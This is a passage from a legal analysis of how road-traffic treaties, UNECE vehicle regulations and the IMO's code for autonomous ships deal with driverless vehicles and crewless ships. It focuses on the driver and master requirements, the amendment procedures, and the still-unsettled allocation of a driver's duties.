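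A system outside those rules qualifies if it "can be overridden or switched off by the driver". This clause writes something close to the power-to-intervene reading of control into the treaty. Böning and Canny consider it a rather low standard and think it works against the legal certainty the amendment was supposed to bring. A car whose driver can switch the system off may satisfy the clause even if the driver would need several seconds to realize that this was necessary. They also report a milder view, that the second condition was a political compromise and matters less in practice than the first.

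The first condition had the larger long-term effect. It allowed WP.29 to influence what counts as control by revising a technical regulation, without an amendment to the convention. In 2016 this still permitted little. According to Böning and Canny, the steering regulation then in force required automated steering to cut out at 12 kilometres per hour.

The amendment also kept the requirement in Article 8(1) that a vehicle have a driver. It treats the rules on *control* as met and does not mention that article. On the day it took effect, UNECE announced that technologies "transferring driving tasks to the vehicle" were now explicitly allowed in traffic, as Bodyshop Magazine's *Automated driving rules change* (2016) reported. This was true only of vehicles that had a driver. Carrier Management had reported that the driver must be present and able to take the wheel at any time. The new paragraph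 does not require the driver to be present, however, so any such rule would have to come from the older articles.

The amendment also left unclear what the driver could do while the system was working. It did not change the convention's other articles that impose duties on drivers. Some scholars argue that Article 8(5bis) overrides those duties because it is the more specific rule. Böning and Canny doubt this, because several of those duties are more precise than the ones the amendment mentions. They suggest that state practice may eventually settle the question.

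### Eighteen months of silence

Article 49 of the 1968 Road Convention sets the procedure for amendments. A party proposes a text, and the UN Secretary-General sends it to all the others. They have twelve months to accept it, reject it or request a conference. If fewer than one third reject it or request a conference, the amendment counts as accepted and, six months later, takes effect for every party except those that did. Those parties can still accept it afterwards.

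Reaching one third does not necessarily defeat a proposal. The Secretary-General must convene a conference if fewer than half the parties reject the proposal and at least a third, and no fewer than ten, accept it or want a conference. The conference can then adopt the amendment by a two-thirds majority.

| Step | Article 8(5bis) | Article 34bis |
|---|---|---|
| WP.1 adopts the text | 26 March 2014 | Session of 21–25 September 2020 |
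| UN notifies the parties | 23 September 2014 | 14 January 2021 |
| Twelve months to object end | 23 September 2015 | 14 January 2022 |
| UN announces acceptance | 6 October 2015 | 21 January 2022 |
| Amendment takes effect | 23 March 2016 | 14 July 2022 |
| Time from notification | 18 months | 18 months |
| Time from adoption by WP.1 | Almost 24 months | Almost 22 months |

The convention had 73 parties in September 2014, according to the accession dates in the United Nations' record of the treaty, *Convention on Road Traffic*, so blocking the first amendment would have taken roughly 25 objections. By January 2021 it had 84 parties, and blocking the second would have taken about 28. Neither amendment drew close to that many objections. Nearly all parties consented by not responding. The record lists express acceptances of the first amendment only from Finland and Switzerland, and of the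 second only from those two, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands.

Governments sometimes use the right to opt out. In 1993 Denmark, Norway and Sweden rejected a rule giving priority to traffic already on a motorway, and Norway explained that it preferred drivers to take turns merging. Each country was still bound by the amendments in that package that it had not rejected. Norway also has an older reservation excluding Article 8(5), the main sentence on control, but it has still been bound by Article 13.

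The eighteen months have little to do with how controversial an amendment is. A 2004 package took exactly as long, and the United Nations' *Acceptance of Amendments to Articles 25 bis and 32* (2024) reports that a later one, on matters including vehicle lamps, did too. The time WP.1 needs to agree on a text does vary. The first amendment came about three years after the 2011 paper, and the second came five years after a further change was first proposed.

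### The failed attempt to amend the 1949 text

Austria, Belgium, France and Italy, four of the five governments behind the first amendment, also tried to amend the older 1949 Road Convention. The United Nations notified the parties of the four governments' proposal on 3 November 2015 (*Proposition d'amendement aux articles 8 et 22*, 2015).

Article 31 of the 1949 convention, which the United Nations' *Proposal of Amendments to Paragraph 1 of Annex 3* (2015) quotes in full, sets out the amendment procedure. The parties have four months to reply to a proposal, and it passes without a conference only if two thirds of them say they favour it. A quarter of the parties can request a conference instead, but any amendment the conference adopts also needs acceptance by two thirds of the parties. With the 99 parties that Smith counted in 2020, 66 governments have to state their approval, so a government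 that doesn't reply helps to defeat the amendment.

The proposal failed. Smith reported in 2020 that no amendment to the 1949 convention had ever been adopted and that most observers regarded it as effectively unamendable. The Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Proposal of Amendment to Article 1*, which the British government laid before Parliament ahead of the second amendment to the 1968 text, noted that the 1949 convention's parties had not pressed for a change.

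The attempt to amend the 1949 text may have done some harm, because a proposal to permit something suggests that the text does not already permit it. Governments that already consider the text flexible enough would therefore have preferred no proposal. The four proposers could answer that they were only removing a doubt.

### Readings that bound nobody

WP.1 began discussing further steps before the first amendment took effect. GlobalAutoRegs' *Autonomous Driving* reports that in March 2015 WP.1's secretariat told WP.29 that it knew of no objections so far and that the next session would consider how to go further. In July, Belgium and Sweden proposed amending Article 8 again. WP.1 spent most of the next five years on texts that needed no ratification, though draft amendments stayed on its agenda.

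NRSO's *UNECE* (2017), a notice from a Greek road safety observatory, records that in March 2017 the chair of WP.1's expert group on automated driving presented a draft "common understanding" of both conventions. This was potentially the most useful of the non-binding texts, because a shared reading accepted by all the parties would have been a subsequent agreement under the Law of Treaties Convention and would have covered the 1949 text without the 66 letters. But no such agreement emerged, and three years later Smith was still describing three incompatible readings.

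WP.1 made more progress on a narrower issue, and by October 2017 it had identified circumstances in which a driver may do something other than drive. Smith cites this as an example of WP.1's creativity, because the 2006 amendment to Article 8(6) discourages such activities. The amendment's English, French and Russian texts are all authentic but differ in strictness. The English requires drivers to "minimize" other activities, the French says they must avoid them, and the Russian says only that they should. Under the English text, a driver who reads email while a system drives might claim to have kept other activities to the minimum that safety requires, though that is a generous reading.

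In September 2018, WP.1 adopted by consensus a resolution on highly and fully automated vehicles. It recommends, among other things, that automated driving systems comply with traffic rules and respond to unforeseen situations in ways that minimize danger. It also addresses governments and the people who use these vehicles.

Governments disagreed about the resolution's legal significance as soon as they adopted it. Those that thought the conventions already allowed automated driving saw it as strong evidence for their reading, because WP.1 was unlikely to issue guidance on deploying something illegal. Others saw it as a first step towards an amendment, and pointed out that its recommendations could apply alongside the existing driver requirement. The second group has the better legal argument, because the governments agreed on how automated vehicles should behave while still disputing whether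 Article 8 permits them. They therefore had no shared reading that could count as a subsequent agreement.

Some of the governments that wanted an amendment lost patience. They hinted that they might send a proposal to the Secretary-General without WP.1's endorsement, or leave the convention and rejoin with a reservation. Article 49 made the first threat credible. Another suggestion was a separate convention on automated driving, but states that considered the old treaties an obstacle would still have faced that obstacle unless every party to those treaties joined the new one.

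### Article 34bis, phrase by phrase

In July 2020 Belgium, Finland, France, Luxembourg, Portugal, Russia, Sweden and Switzerland submitted the *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (UNECE, 2020). WP.1 adopted it that September. Under the new Article 34bis, the requirement that every moving vehicle have a driver is "deemed to be satisfied while the vehicle is using an ...", provided the system complies with certain rules.

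The phrase "deemed to be satisfied" leaves Article 8(1) in force. The clause provides only that the requirement to have a driver is met, not that the software is a driver or even that a driver exists. The word "deemed" let governments that believed Article 8(1) prohibited driverless cars treat the amendment as a change in the law, while those that believed it never had could treat it as a confirmation. Smith calls the ambiguity deliberate. The British government held the second view, and its memorandum calls the amendment "merely clarificatory" and no more than a restatement of what the country was already doing. The new article's position directly after Article 34, which is headed "Exemptions", fits that description somewhat less well.

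The words "while the vehicle is using" limit the clause to times when the system is in use. A car that has such a system but is not using it needs a driver like any other, and the requirement returns as soon as the system hands over or switches off. An empty car would then have to stop, which would also solve the legal problem, because Article 8(1) applies only to moving vehicles.

An "automated driving system" uses hardware and software "to exercise dynamic control of a vehicle on a sustained basis". Dynamic control means performing "all the real-time operational and tactical functions" that driving the vehicle involves. The definition lists steering and speed, monitoring the road, responding to events in traffic, and planning and signalling manoeuvres. Because the system must perform all of these functions, one that steers and brakes but relies on a person to watch the road does not exercise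 dynamic control. It remains under Article 8(5bis), and the person is still the driver. Choosing the destination is not on the list, so a passenger can do that without taking part in the driving, at least as Article 34bis defines it.

The word "sustained" excludes systems that act only for a moment, such as an emergency brake. The French draft used "ininterrompue" (uninterrupted), which the revised version replaced with "prolongée" (prolonged). With the earlier word, someone might have argued that a system that sometimes hands control back to a person did not qualify.

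The system must then comply with two sets of rules. The first is domestic technical regulations and any applicable international instrument on vehicles, which may include the 1958 and 1998 agreements, according to the proposal's explanatory memorandum. The second is "domestic legislation governing operation", meaning national law on how people may use such vehicles. It is less clear what happens in a country that has no such legislation. The more natural reading is that the clause has no effect there, because its last sentence confines it to the territory where "the relevant domestic technical regulations and legislation governing operation apply". One could also say that a system complies with rules that do not exist, in which case the clause would still apply.

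That territorial limit is the other large difference from the first amendment, which has none. The convention normally obliges each party to admit foreign vehicles and drivers that meet its conditions, but Article 34bis creates no such obligation for automated vehicles. According to the memorandum, no party has to accept them, or take action to prevent them, merely because another party allows them. A lorry could therefore be allowed to drive itself in one country but need a person at the wheel after crossing the border into another.

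### Objections to the deeming clause

An obvious objection is that the clause is a fiction, because it treats the driver requirement as met in an empty car, where it plainly is not met in the ordinary sense. Stanford CIS raised a similar difficulty in 2012 about an American rule that treated the person who engages the system as the driver. It questioned whether a motor vehicle department could lawfully deem someone to be the driver of a vehicle that, according to the statute, drives itself. But a department has to stay within the statute, whereas the parties to a treaty can amend their own text. When they follow the amendment procedure, they are not restricted by the principle that an interpretation must not leave a treaty phrase with virtually no effect. The remaining objection is mostly about candour, since an explicit exception would have been easier for the public to understand.

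The 1949 convention gave diplomats a reason to avoid an open exception. If the 1968 text needed an exception to allow driverless cars, then the nearly identical 1949 text, which has none, would seem to forbid them. A state party to both conventions might have to argue that the same car has a driver under one but not the other. Smith quotes the experts who drafted the clause, who replied that parties to the 1949 convention could continue to read it as allowing automated driving.

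The reply is useful in diplomacy because no government has to give up its position, but it would help less in court. A judge in a country bound only by the 1949 convention could note that the parties to the later treaty chose to amend it, and draw the inference that the drafters hoped to avoid. The British answer, that the amendment only clarified matters, is one government's view of what all the parties did.

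Other critics might object that a convention meant to make traffic rules uniform now has a rule whose effect stops at each national border, so carmakers must satisfy every country separately. The sponsors answer that governments kept control over their own roads, and without that assurance the amendment probably would not have passed so quietly. The amendment did not standardize the national rules, a task that fell partly to the vehicle regulations WP.29 was preparing.

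The most practically important objection is that declaring Article 8(1) satisfied does not assign the driver's other duties to anyone. Under Article 31, a driver or other road user involved in an accident must stop, identify themselves to the others involved if asked and, if someone is hurt, notify the police and normally wait for them. Article 6 requires road users to obey an officer directing traffic. According to the British memorandum, each country can use its domestic law to ensure that the duties normally placed on a driver "are still fulfilled". That is a reasonable answer for a country with a detailed statute, but the clause sets no minimum for the others. A person injured by an empty car abroad may find that local law makes nobody responsible for stopping and helping.

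Smith suggested that companies could fill the gap. A developer that supervises its vehicles, updates their software and maintains their data is in a sense driving them, and a future instrument could address such companies directly. Article 34bis does not address companies directly, and the later attempt at a separate convention has not yet produced a treaty that does.

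## Road traffic from 2021 to 2026: vehicle rules adopted, a traffic convention not concluded

WP.1 and WP.29 worked on driverless cars at the same time. WP.1 sought a treaty on how people use the cars and who is responsible for them, while WP.29 wrote rules on how manufacturers show that the cars are safe. By the end of 2026, WP.29 had adopted its rules, but WP.1 had not concluded a treaty.

### A treaty draft due in May 2023

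WP.1 gave the treaty work to a group of experts whose official name included the words "new legal instrument". The group's first plan, UNECE's *Programme of work of the Group of Experts* (2022), drew on a paper by France, Germany and Sweden. The group was to identify by May 2022 which road safety problems a treaty could address, and by December to recommend a type of instrument and sketch a table of contents. An initial set of legal provisions for automated vehicles in international traffic was due in May 2023. According to a footnote, all these dates might slip.

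In February 2023 the Inland Transport Committee, the UNECE body above both WP.1 and WP.29, made a decision that led to revised terms of reference for the group of experts. According to the Geneva Internet Platform's *UNECE 7th session of the Group of Experts* (2023), that revision was the main business of a meeting held six months after the draft provisions were due. At the end of 2024 the experts were still discussing basic questions. Their agenda included the meaning of "driver", the roles people might have while a system drives, and a line-by-line review of both road conventions (UNECE, 2024). Sweden's expert proposed working serially instead of in parallel, presumably so that the group could settle one question before starting the next.

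WP.1 asked the Committee to extend the group's mandate to June 2027, according to UNECE's *Annotated Provisional Agenda for the eighty-seventh Session* (2024). In February 2025 the Committee made several requests to WP.1 in its Decision 16. A year later WP.1 was responding to them through a new informal working group on the safe use of automated driving systems in traffic. UNECE's *Annotated Provisional Agenda for the eighty-eighth session* (2026) lists only this group under WP.1's work, so the Committee apparently did not grant the extension. The new group's name, unlike the earlier group's, does not mention a legal instrument.

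Japan, Switzerland and the United States co-chair the group. Japan and the United States have joined only the 1949 Road Convention, and Switzerland only the 1968 one, so both conventions are represented among the chairs. WP.1 has approved the group's terms of reference and received a report on its progress. Those appear to be the group's only public results up to late 2026, and there is no sign of a draft convention.

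### From motorway lanes to the whole driving task

WP.29 started with a much narrower problem, the approval of automated lane keeping systems. UN Regulation 157, adopted in June 2020 and in force since January 2021, sets the conditions. At first it limited these systems to 60 kilometres per hour, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. A later amendment raised the limit to 130 kilometres per hour and allowed lane changes. Somebody has to stay in the driver's seat, and if that person ignores a request to take over, the car stops by itself. This is Level 3 on the industry's five-level scale. The Star's *UN* (2024) explains that at this level the driver is not driving while the system is on but must resume when prompted.

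A general rule for automated driving took about ten years to develop. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which reproduces the session reports, Canada's representative traces the work back to early groups on automated driving and automatic steering. GRVA, the working party on automated vehicles that WP.29 set up in 2018, spent the last five of those years drafting. It approved two nearly identical texts in January 2026 and made final corrections in May, and the governments voted on the texts on 24 June.

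### What stands in for the driver's competence

A human driver usually proves competence once, in a test, and after that the authorities mostly rely on penalties. The June 2026 rules make the manufacturer responsible for proving competence for as long as the vehicles are in use. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the American law firm Sidley, describes how the parts of the draft rules work together.

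The manufacturer must first have a safety management system, a set of company procedures covering safety during development, production and the vehicle's use on the road. Internal and external auditors check the system periodically. Because the requirement applies to the organization, a company could fail it even if its vehicles had never been in a collision.

The rules centre on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the automated driving system (ADS) is free from unreasonable risk. A company seeking approval for a taxi that drives itself at night, for example, must define the conditions the taxi is built for, including the types of road, speed limits, weather and light. It must then identify the hazards, such as a pedestrian in dark clothes, and explain how the design deals with each. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and the company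 must also show that its simulator is credible. The authority can demand demonstrations or further tests before it accepts the argument.

Once the taxi is in service, the manufacturer must monitor how the vehicle performs, investigate and report safety-relevant events, and update the hazard assessment with what it learns. The vehicle records safety data in a standard format, protected against tampering. Licensing offices seldom learn how licensed drivers are driving unless a case reaches court, so the monitoring requirements are stricter for automated vehicles than for human drivers.

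The rules are less exact about how well an ADS must drive. It must perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), but the rules set no crash rate or other number for judging whether it does. Japan's representative told WP.29 that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail criteria. Khastgir (2026), in *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN*, counts this departure from traditional vehicle regulation among the text's key features. A fixed test would probably have become outdated, and manufacturers could have tuned their cars to pass it. But the company seeking approval writes its own safety case, and two authorities could read the same one and disagree.

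WP.29's experts are preparing guidance to make the authorities' judgements more uniform. Papers from their October 2026 meeting, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, show that much remains to be done. Britain listed requirements and assessments that have no counterpart in the other set. Japan raised the problem of "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. It can be hard to find out why such a model acted as it did, which complicates a form of approval that depends on explaining why each hazard is under control.

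### Two votes, two kinds of obligation

WP.29 adopted the rules under two agreements because the agreements have different members. Under the 1958 Agreement, authorities approve vehicles before sale and recognize each other's approvals. The 1998 Agreement has no mutual recognition, so countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, can join.

| | UN Regulation 185 | Global Technical Regulation 26 |
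|---|---|---|
| Parent treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Vote needed | Qualified majority | Consensus |
| Result on 24 June 2026 | Unanimous; more than half of the 62 parties took part | 13 votes in favour, including Canada, China and the United States |
| Position in early December 2026 | Still a draft; six months for objections end around 30 January 2027 | Established since the vote |
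| Who must apply it | Every party that has not notified its disagreement or a later starting date | Nobody until a country puts it into national law |

The notice that started the objection period (United Nations, 2026) is dated 30 July. The regulation fails only if more than a fifth of the 62 parties object, meaning at least thirteen; otherwise it takes effect on the day of its adoption. Thirteen objections would be surprising after a unanimous vote. According to CTV News, GRVA's secretary told reporters to expect the regulation to take effect in January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a much earlier date, about a month after the vote, but that does not fit the notice.

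Parties to the 1998 Agreement have a lighter duty. They should start a national process to adopt all or part of the text, and a country that decides it cannot do so explains why in writing, according to the *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from NHTSA, the US federal vehicle safety agency. Sidley says the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations, and notes that federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, which a safety case is not. China told GRVA that its own regulation builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions.

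At the same session, WP.29 adopted about ninety amendments to older vehicle regulations, which had been written for cars with drivers. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026), the amendments allow those regulations to apply to automated vehicles, "including those without manual controls". The new Regulation 185 also affects the 1968 Road Convention, because Article 34bis of the convention covers only systems that comply with the applicable vehicle rules, which will soon include Regulation 185 in countries that apply it.

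### Why the vehicle rules passed

Procedure alone does not explain why the vehicle rules were adopted and the traffic convention was not concluded. Under the 1958 Agreement, a majority can adopt a text and silence counts as consent, whereas a new convention binds only the states that join it. But the 1998 Agreement requires consensus, and the United States, China and the European Union still reached it. Their vote did not commit them to much, since any of them can decline to adopt the text at home. However, a government with doubts about a traffic convention could also have stayed out, so freedom to opt out cannot be the whole difference.

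The subject of each instrument probably matters more. A treaty on automated vehicles in traffic has to settle who the driver is, or who takes over the driver's duties if there is none. Governments had read the existing driver requirement in three incompatible ways, and any clear answer would have contradicted the reading under which some of them had already allowed vehicles onto the road. Vehicle rules avoid this question because they apply to the manufacturer, whoever the driver is.

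WP.29's disagreements were also easier to postpone. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the group Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". Some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and participants postponed the matter until July. Negotiators could not postpone defining "driver" in the same way, because most of a traffic convention depends on that definition.

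There was also more demand for common vehicle rules than for a new traffic convention. Carmakers want to sell one design in many countries, and their association, OICA, took part in the WP.29 talks throughout. A robotaxi company that works city by city gains little from a treaty on cross-border traffic. Governments did not need one to allow driverless cars at home, because Article 34bis already covered parties to the 1968 convention, and some parties to the 1949 convention thought its text was flexible enough.

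More time alone may not produce a treaty, because the expert group was still discussing definitions after about three years and its successor has no evident mandate to write one. It is still possible that the treaty only needs longer, since WP.29 took a decade and the expert group had only those three years, during which the technology was changing quickly.

### Who owes the driver's duties

The new rules make the manufacturer responsible for how the system performs, but they do not specify who must stop and help after a collision or who pays the fine for an illegal turn. OICA welcomed the drafts in March 2026 but told WP.29 that countries still needed to harmonize their rules on the *use* of these systems. The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, says in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that users should not be held responsible while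 the system drives, and that the "fallback user", the person who must be ready to take over, should be defined consistently.

The gap is most serious during a handover. The driver requirement returns when the system stops driving, so after a crash a court may need to know who was driving at a particular second. In autumn 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council pointed out that the adopted text does not clearly define when a system-initiated handover begins. They proposed that the ADS should keep safe control until the handover is complete and withdraw gradually as the person takes over. A person would count as ready only once they were physically able to work the controls and had responded appropriately. If nobody was ready in time, the car would abandon the handover and bring itself to a safe state. The proposals are sensible, but they are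 still requests for amendments.

Remote staff cause a different difficulty. A British paper for the same meeting distinguishes remote driving, in which a person performs the driving task from elsewhere, from remote assistance, in which a person supplies information while the ADS keeps driving. The word "driver" would fit a remote driver, who resembles aviation's remote pilot, fairly easily, but it fits a remote assistant badly. An employee might do both jobs in one shift, and so gain and lose a driver's duties several times. WP.1 has also been discussing remote driving but has not agreed on a rule.

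### At the border

Once Regulation 185 is in force, a manufacturer with an approval from one party to the 1958 Agreement can sell the vehicle in the others without further checks. Letting the vehicle drive itself could still be illegal where it is sold, because Article 34bis leaves each country to decide whether to allow that on its own territory.

Mutual recognition also means relying on another authority's judgement of a safety case. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether the regulation's competence requirements for approval authorities would also apply to authorities receiving a vehicle approved elsewhere. Britain replied that they applied only to the authority granting the approval. The 1958 Agreement normally works this way, and this causes few problems when an approval rests on a measured braking distance. When it rests on a safety case, the receiving country's officials may not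 be equipped to check the judgement they are accepting.

Local traffic rules add a further complication because, under Regulation 157, a manufacturer declares that its system complies with the rules of the country where it will operate. In January 2026, five years after the regulation took effect, GRVA's agenda (UNECE, 2026) still included how authorities should inform each other when a manufacturer plans to introduce the system in more countries. Border questions belong to both WP.29 and WP.1, so neither can fully resolve them alone. GlobalAutoRegs' *Structuring of activities for coordination between WP.1 and WP.29* (2023) describes a proposal for more structured cooperation that WP.29 received that year. WP.1 later suggested a joint special session in Santiago de Chile in November 2026.

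### Driverless services under the 1949 text

American companies deployed automated vehicles without waiting for any of these texts. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, was providing more than half a million rides a week in November 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The United States has no federal performance standard for automated driving, and NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) reports only that work on one has begun. For now, NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes and grants exemptions for vehicles that do not meet ordinary standards, such as those without a steering wheel. Individual states set most of the remaining rules.

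California exercised state control on 11 November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several of the cars had entered a construction closure on a freeway, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. After the ban, it paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year but continued its service on city streets. Traffic law normally requires a driver to obey police who direct traffic. California could enforce that duty against the company without deciding who, if anyone, the driver was.

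The effect of these services on the 1949 Road Convention is harder to judge. Its Article 8 still requires every vehicle to have a driver, and the United States has no Article 34bis to rely on. Decisions by American authorities to allow the rides count as practice under the treaty if they rest on a view that Article 8 permits them, but the rides themselves are a company's conduct and do not count. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than with comparable human drivers. This supports an argument from the convention's purpose, which is safety, but does not satisfy the requirement for a driver.

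Other governments' practice is weaker evidence than the size of the industry suggests. Robotaxi fleets in China and the United States together reached 8,000 vehicles in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures that CTV News cites, but mainland China has joined neither road convention, so its share does not count as practice under either. Britain, which is a party to both, planned its first trials of automated passenger services for late 2026. Even with Britain included, the practice comes from only a few of the 99 parties to the 1949 convention. The other parties' silence is weak evidence that they agree, because a taxi that never leaves Phoenix gives France little reason to react. If a driverless lorry reached a border between two parties to the 1949 convention, the government on the far side would have to admit it or turn it back, and its reasons would be better evidence of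 how the parties read Article 8 than taxi rides within one country.

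## Shipping from 2017 to 2026: crewless ships and the duties of the master

Most large cargo ships sail between countries, so an owner who removes the crew from one soon needs other governments to accept the crewless ship. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) took up the subject in 2017, and in May 2026 it adopted a code for cargo ships that run autonomously or under remote control. The code is voluntary, but IMO plans a binding version for 2032. Until then, the older sea treaties apply in full, and they assign nearly every important task to a person, often the master, who commands the ship.

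### The people a ship is supposed to have

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea of 1982 (UNCLOS) is the framework treaty for the oceans. Article 94 requires the state whose flag a ship flies to ensure that the ship is "in the charge of a master and officers" with suitable qualifications. The crew must be "appropriate in qualification and numbers" for the ship's type, size, machinery and equipment. Neither phrase explicitly requires anyone to be on board. A master in an office can be in charge of a ship, and a lawyer could argue that the appropriate crew for a sufficiently well-equipped ship is zero. The second argument is weaker, because requiring a crew to be qualified suggests that there must be one.

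SOLAS is similarly flexible about crew size. Ships must be "sufficiently and efficiently manned", and the flag state gives each ship a document that sets its minimum safe crew.

Rule 5 of the 1972 collision regulations requires every vessel to keep a proper look-out "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means". Because the rule applies to the vessel, cameras and microphones could arguably provide the sight and hearing. The words "as well as" weaken this reading, since they add radar and other instruments to sight and hearing rather than allow them as a replacement. A person ashore who watches the pictures and listens to the sound has a stronger case for compliance. Rule 2 also calls for the precautions required by "the ordinary practice of seamen", a standard that is hard to write into software.

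The watchkeeping rules are much stricter about where seafarers must be. The 1978 convention on seafarers' training, certification and watchkeeping (the STCW Convention) applies to seafarers "serving on board". Its regulations require the officer in charge of a navigational watch to be physically present on the bridge or in a "directly associated location", such as the chartroom.

The master also has a duty to rescue people in distress. Article 98 of UNCLOS requires flag states to impose this duty, and SOLAS imposes it on the master directly.

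IMO cannot amend UNCLOS, and the convention's parties would struggle to amend it because a single objection defeats a proposal under the convention's simplified procedure. But Article 94 also requires flag states to conform to "generally accepted international regulations, procedures and practices", and in shipping most of these come from IMO. IMO can therefore affect what Article 94 requires by changing its own rules, much as WP.29 can affect what counts as control of a car.

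### The scoping exercise of 2018 to 2021

IMO began by reviewing its existing treaties. In 2018 its Maritime Safety Committee, which is responsible for SOLAS, the collision regulations and the STCW Convention, started a "regulatory scoping exercise" on maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS). These are ships that can operate to varying degrees without human interaction, and the Committee sorted them into four degrees of autonomy.

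| Degree | Seafarers on board | Who or what runs the ship |
|---|---|---|
| One | Yes, ready to take control | The crew, with some automated processes |
| Two | Yes, able to take over | People at another location |
| Three | No | People at another location |
| Four | Not specified | The ship's own operating system |

The ITF, the international federation of transport workers' unions, pointed out a gap in the definition of degree four in its account of an IMO working group. Under that definition, seafarers with specific duties could still be on board an "unmanned ship".

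Volunteer governments then went through the treaties one provision at a time and decided, for each degree of autonomy, whether the provision applied and prevented the ship from operating, applied without causing difficulty, applied but needed amendment or clarification, or did not apply at all. For Rule 5, the answer depends on the degree. The rule causes no trouble with a crew on the bridge, but with an operator ashore, somebody has to decide whether a video picture counts as sight, and at degree four there may be no person keeping watch.

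After this analysis, the governments chose among four outcomes for each treaty: (1) using equivalents the treaty already allowed or agreeing on an interpretation, (2) amending the treaty, (3) writing a new instrument, or (4) none of these. They could combine the first three.

The Committee finished its review in May 2021. IMO (2021) gave high priority to clarifying the terms "master", "crew" and "responsible person", which recur across the treaties. It was also unclear whether a remote operator was a seafarer, which affects whether the STCW Convention covers that person. The Committee preferred to address the gaps together in a single new instrument, because amending each treaty separately could have given the same word several meanings. IMO's Legal Committee, which reviewed treaties on liability and related subjects, concluded that those treaties could accommodate autonomous ships without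 major adjustments.

The degrees were useful for sorting problems but awkward as a basis for rules, because a ship could change degree several times in one voyage. It might steer itself across open sea, take commands from shore near the coast and carry a crew into port.

The provisions on the human element took longest to settle. Marine Link (2023) reported that a working group agreed in June 2023 that the STCW Convention applied to seafarers on board a MASS. The group treated masters and operators ashore as a separate case. At the time, IMO expected to adopt its new instrument by 2025. A British-led draft paper in the files of the Council of the EU proposed checking the whole text again for its treatment of the human element, because the previous check had used an earlier draft. Negotiators were still finishing the chapters on the human element in autumn 2025.

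### What the MASS Code covers

The International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code) took effect on 1 July 2026. Its text is annexed to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). The Code covers cargo ships to which SOLAS applies, but not high-speed craft, warships or other government ships on non-commercial service. Flag states use it where they consider compliance with other rules "impracticable or insufficient".

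The Code dropped the four degrees of autonomy and classifies individual functions instead of whole ships. If software handles collision avoidance on a fully crewed ship, that function comes under the Code, but the rest of the ship may not. Extra automation makes a ship a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) only if it supplements or replaces something the crew would otherwise do.

The detailed chapters are goal-based. Each states a goal, the functional requirements for reaching it and, in many cases, "expected performances" that describe what would meet those requirements. The goal for navigation, for example, is that it be safe. One requirement is that people can override an autonomous navigation system from any place where navigation can be controlled. The override should be immediate, simple to operate and independent of the system. The designer decides how to build it and has to persuade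 the flag state that it works.

Approval resembles the safety case that WP.29 asks of carmakers. The applicant describes what the ship will do and which tasks belong to people and which to machines, and sets the limits within which the ship can operate safely, including its geographic area, the weather, the traffic and the data link. A risk assessment and tests follow, and simulation may not replace a full-scale test. If the ship goes outside its limits, it should enter a "fallback state" chosen in advance. The standard throughout is the safety expected of a conventional ship, which the Code does not quantify either.

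A MASS has no privileges over other ships and must obey the collision regulations. The Code requires its navigation system to maintain "adequate situational awareness", but does not specify whether cameras and microphones satisfy Rule 5, which requires a proper look-out by sight and hearing. Flag states still have to decide that for themselves, and a court hearing a collision case could disagree.

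### A master who may be ashore

Every MASS should have a human master who is responsible for it in every mode of operation and has the means to intervene. The master may be on the ship or in a remote operations centre, a site away from the ship where people can run some or all of its functions. When announcing the Code, IMO (2026) said the master keeps overall responsibility "even if not on board the ship". Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one should be responsible at a time. If anyone is on board, the master should be too.

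ICAO had interpreted "pilot" as someone on board, which excluded remote pilots from the Chicago Convention's licensing article. IMO interpreted "master" to include someone who is not on board, so a person still holds the master's duties under the sea treaties when nobody is on the ship. This fits Article 94 of UNCLOS, which requires a master to be in charge but does not specify from where. It fits less well with the article's reference to officers and a crew, unless the remote operators count as those.

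The Code does not settle whether one person can be master of several ships at once. According to the British-led paper, a joint working group had raised the possibility. The Code allows one centre to operate several ships, each with its own manning document, and does not limit a master to one ship. In an emergency, however, dedicated operators "including the master" should be able to take control until it is over. Someone responsible for three ships could do that for one of them, but probably not for two with emergencies at the same time.

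In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026), the international law scholar Shani Friedman argues from the Code's final draft that the requirement for human oversight seems to contradict the definition of autonomy, and questions whether any function could be completely autonomous in practice. The contradiction is less sharp than that, because the Code treats a function as autonomous if it can determine its own actions "under specified conditions", and a person can stand ready to take over without ever doing so. But the Code does require the people responsible to be "able and prepared" to take over at all times, which rules out an unsupervised ship, the purest version of degree four. Friedman also reads the manning provisions as requiring people on board, but the adopted text lets the manning document assign each role to the ship or to the remote centre.

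### Treating an office as a bridge

Remote operators should be qualified to at least the level the STCW Convention requires of seafarers, with extra training in remote operation. The watchkeeping officer's duty to be physically present on the bridge or in a directly associated location is harder to meet remotely. The Code allows a flag state to consider a remote operations centre to be such a location.

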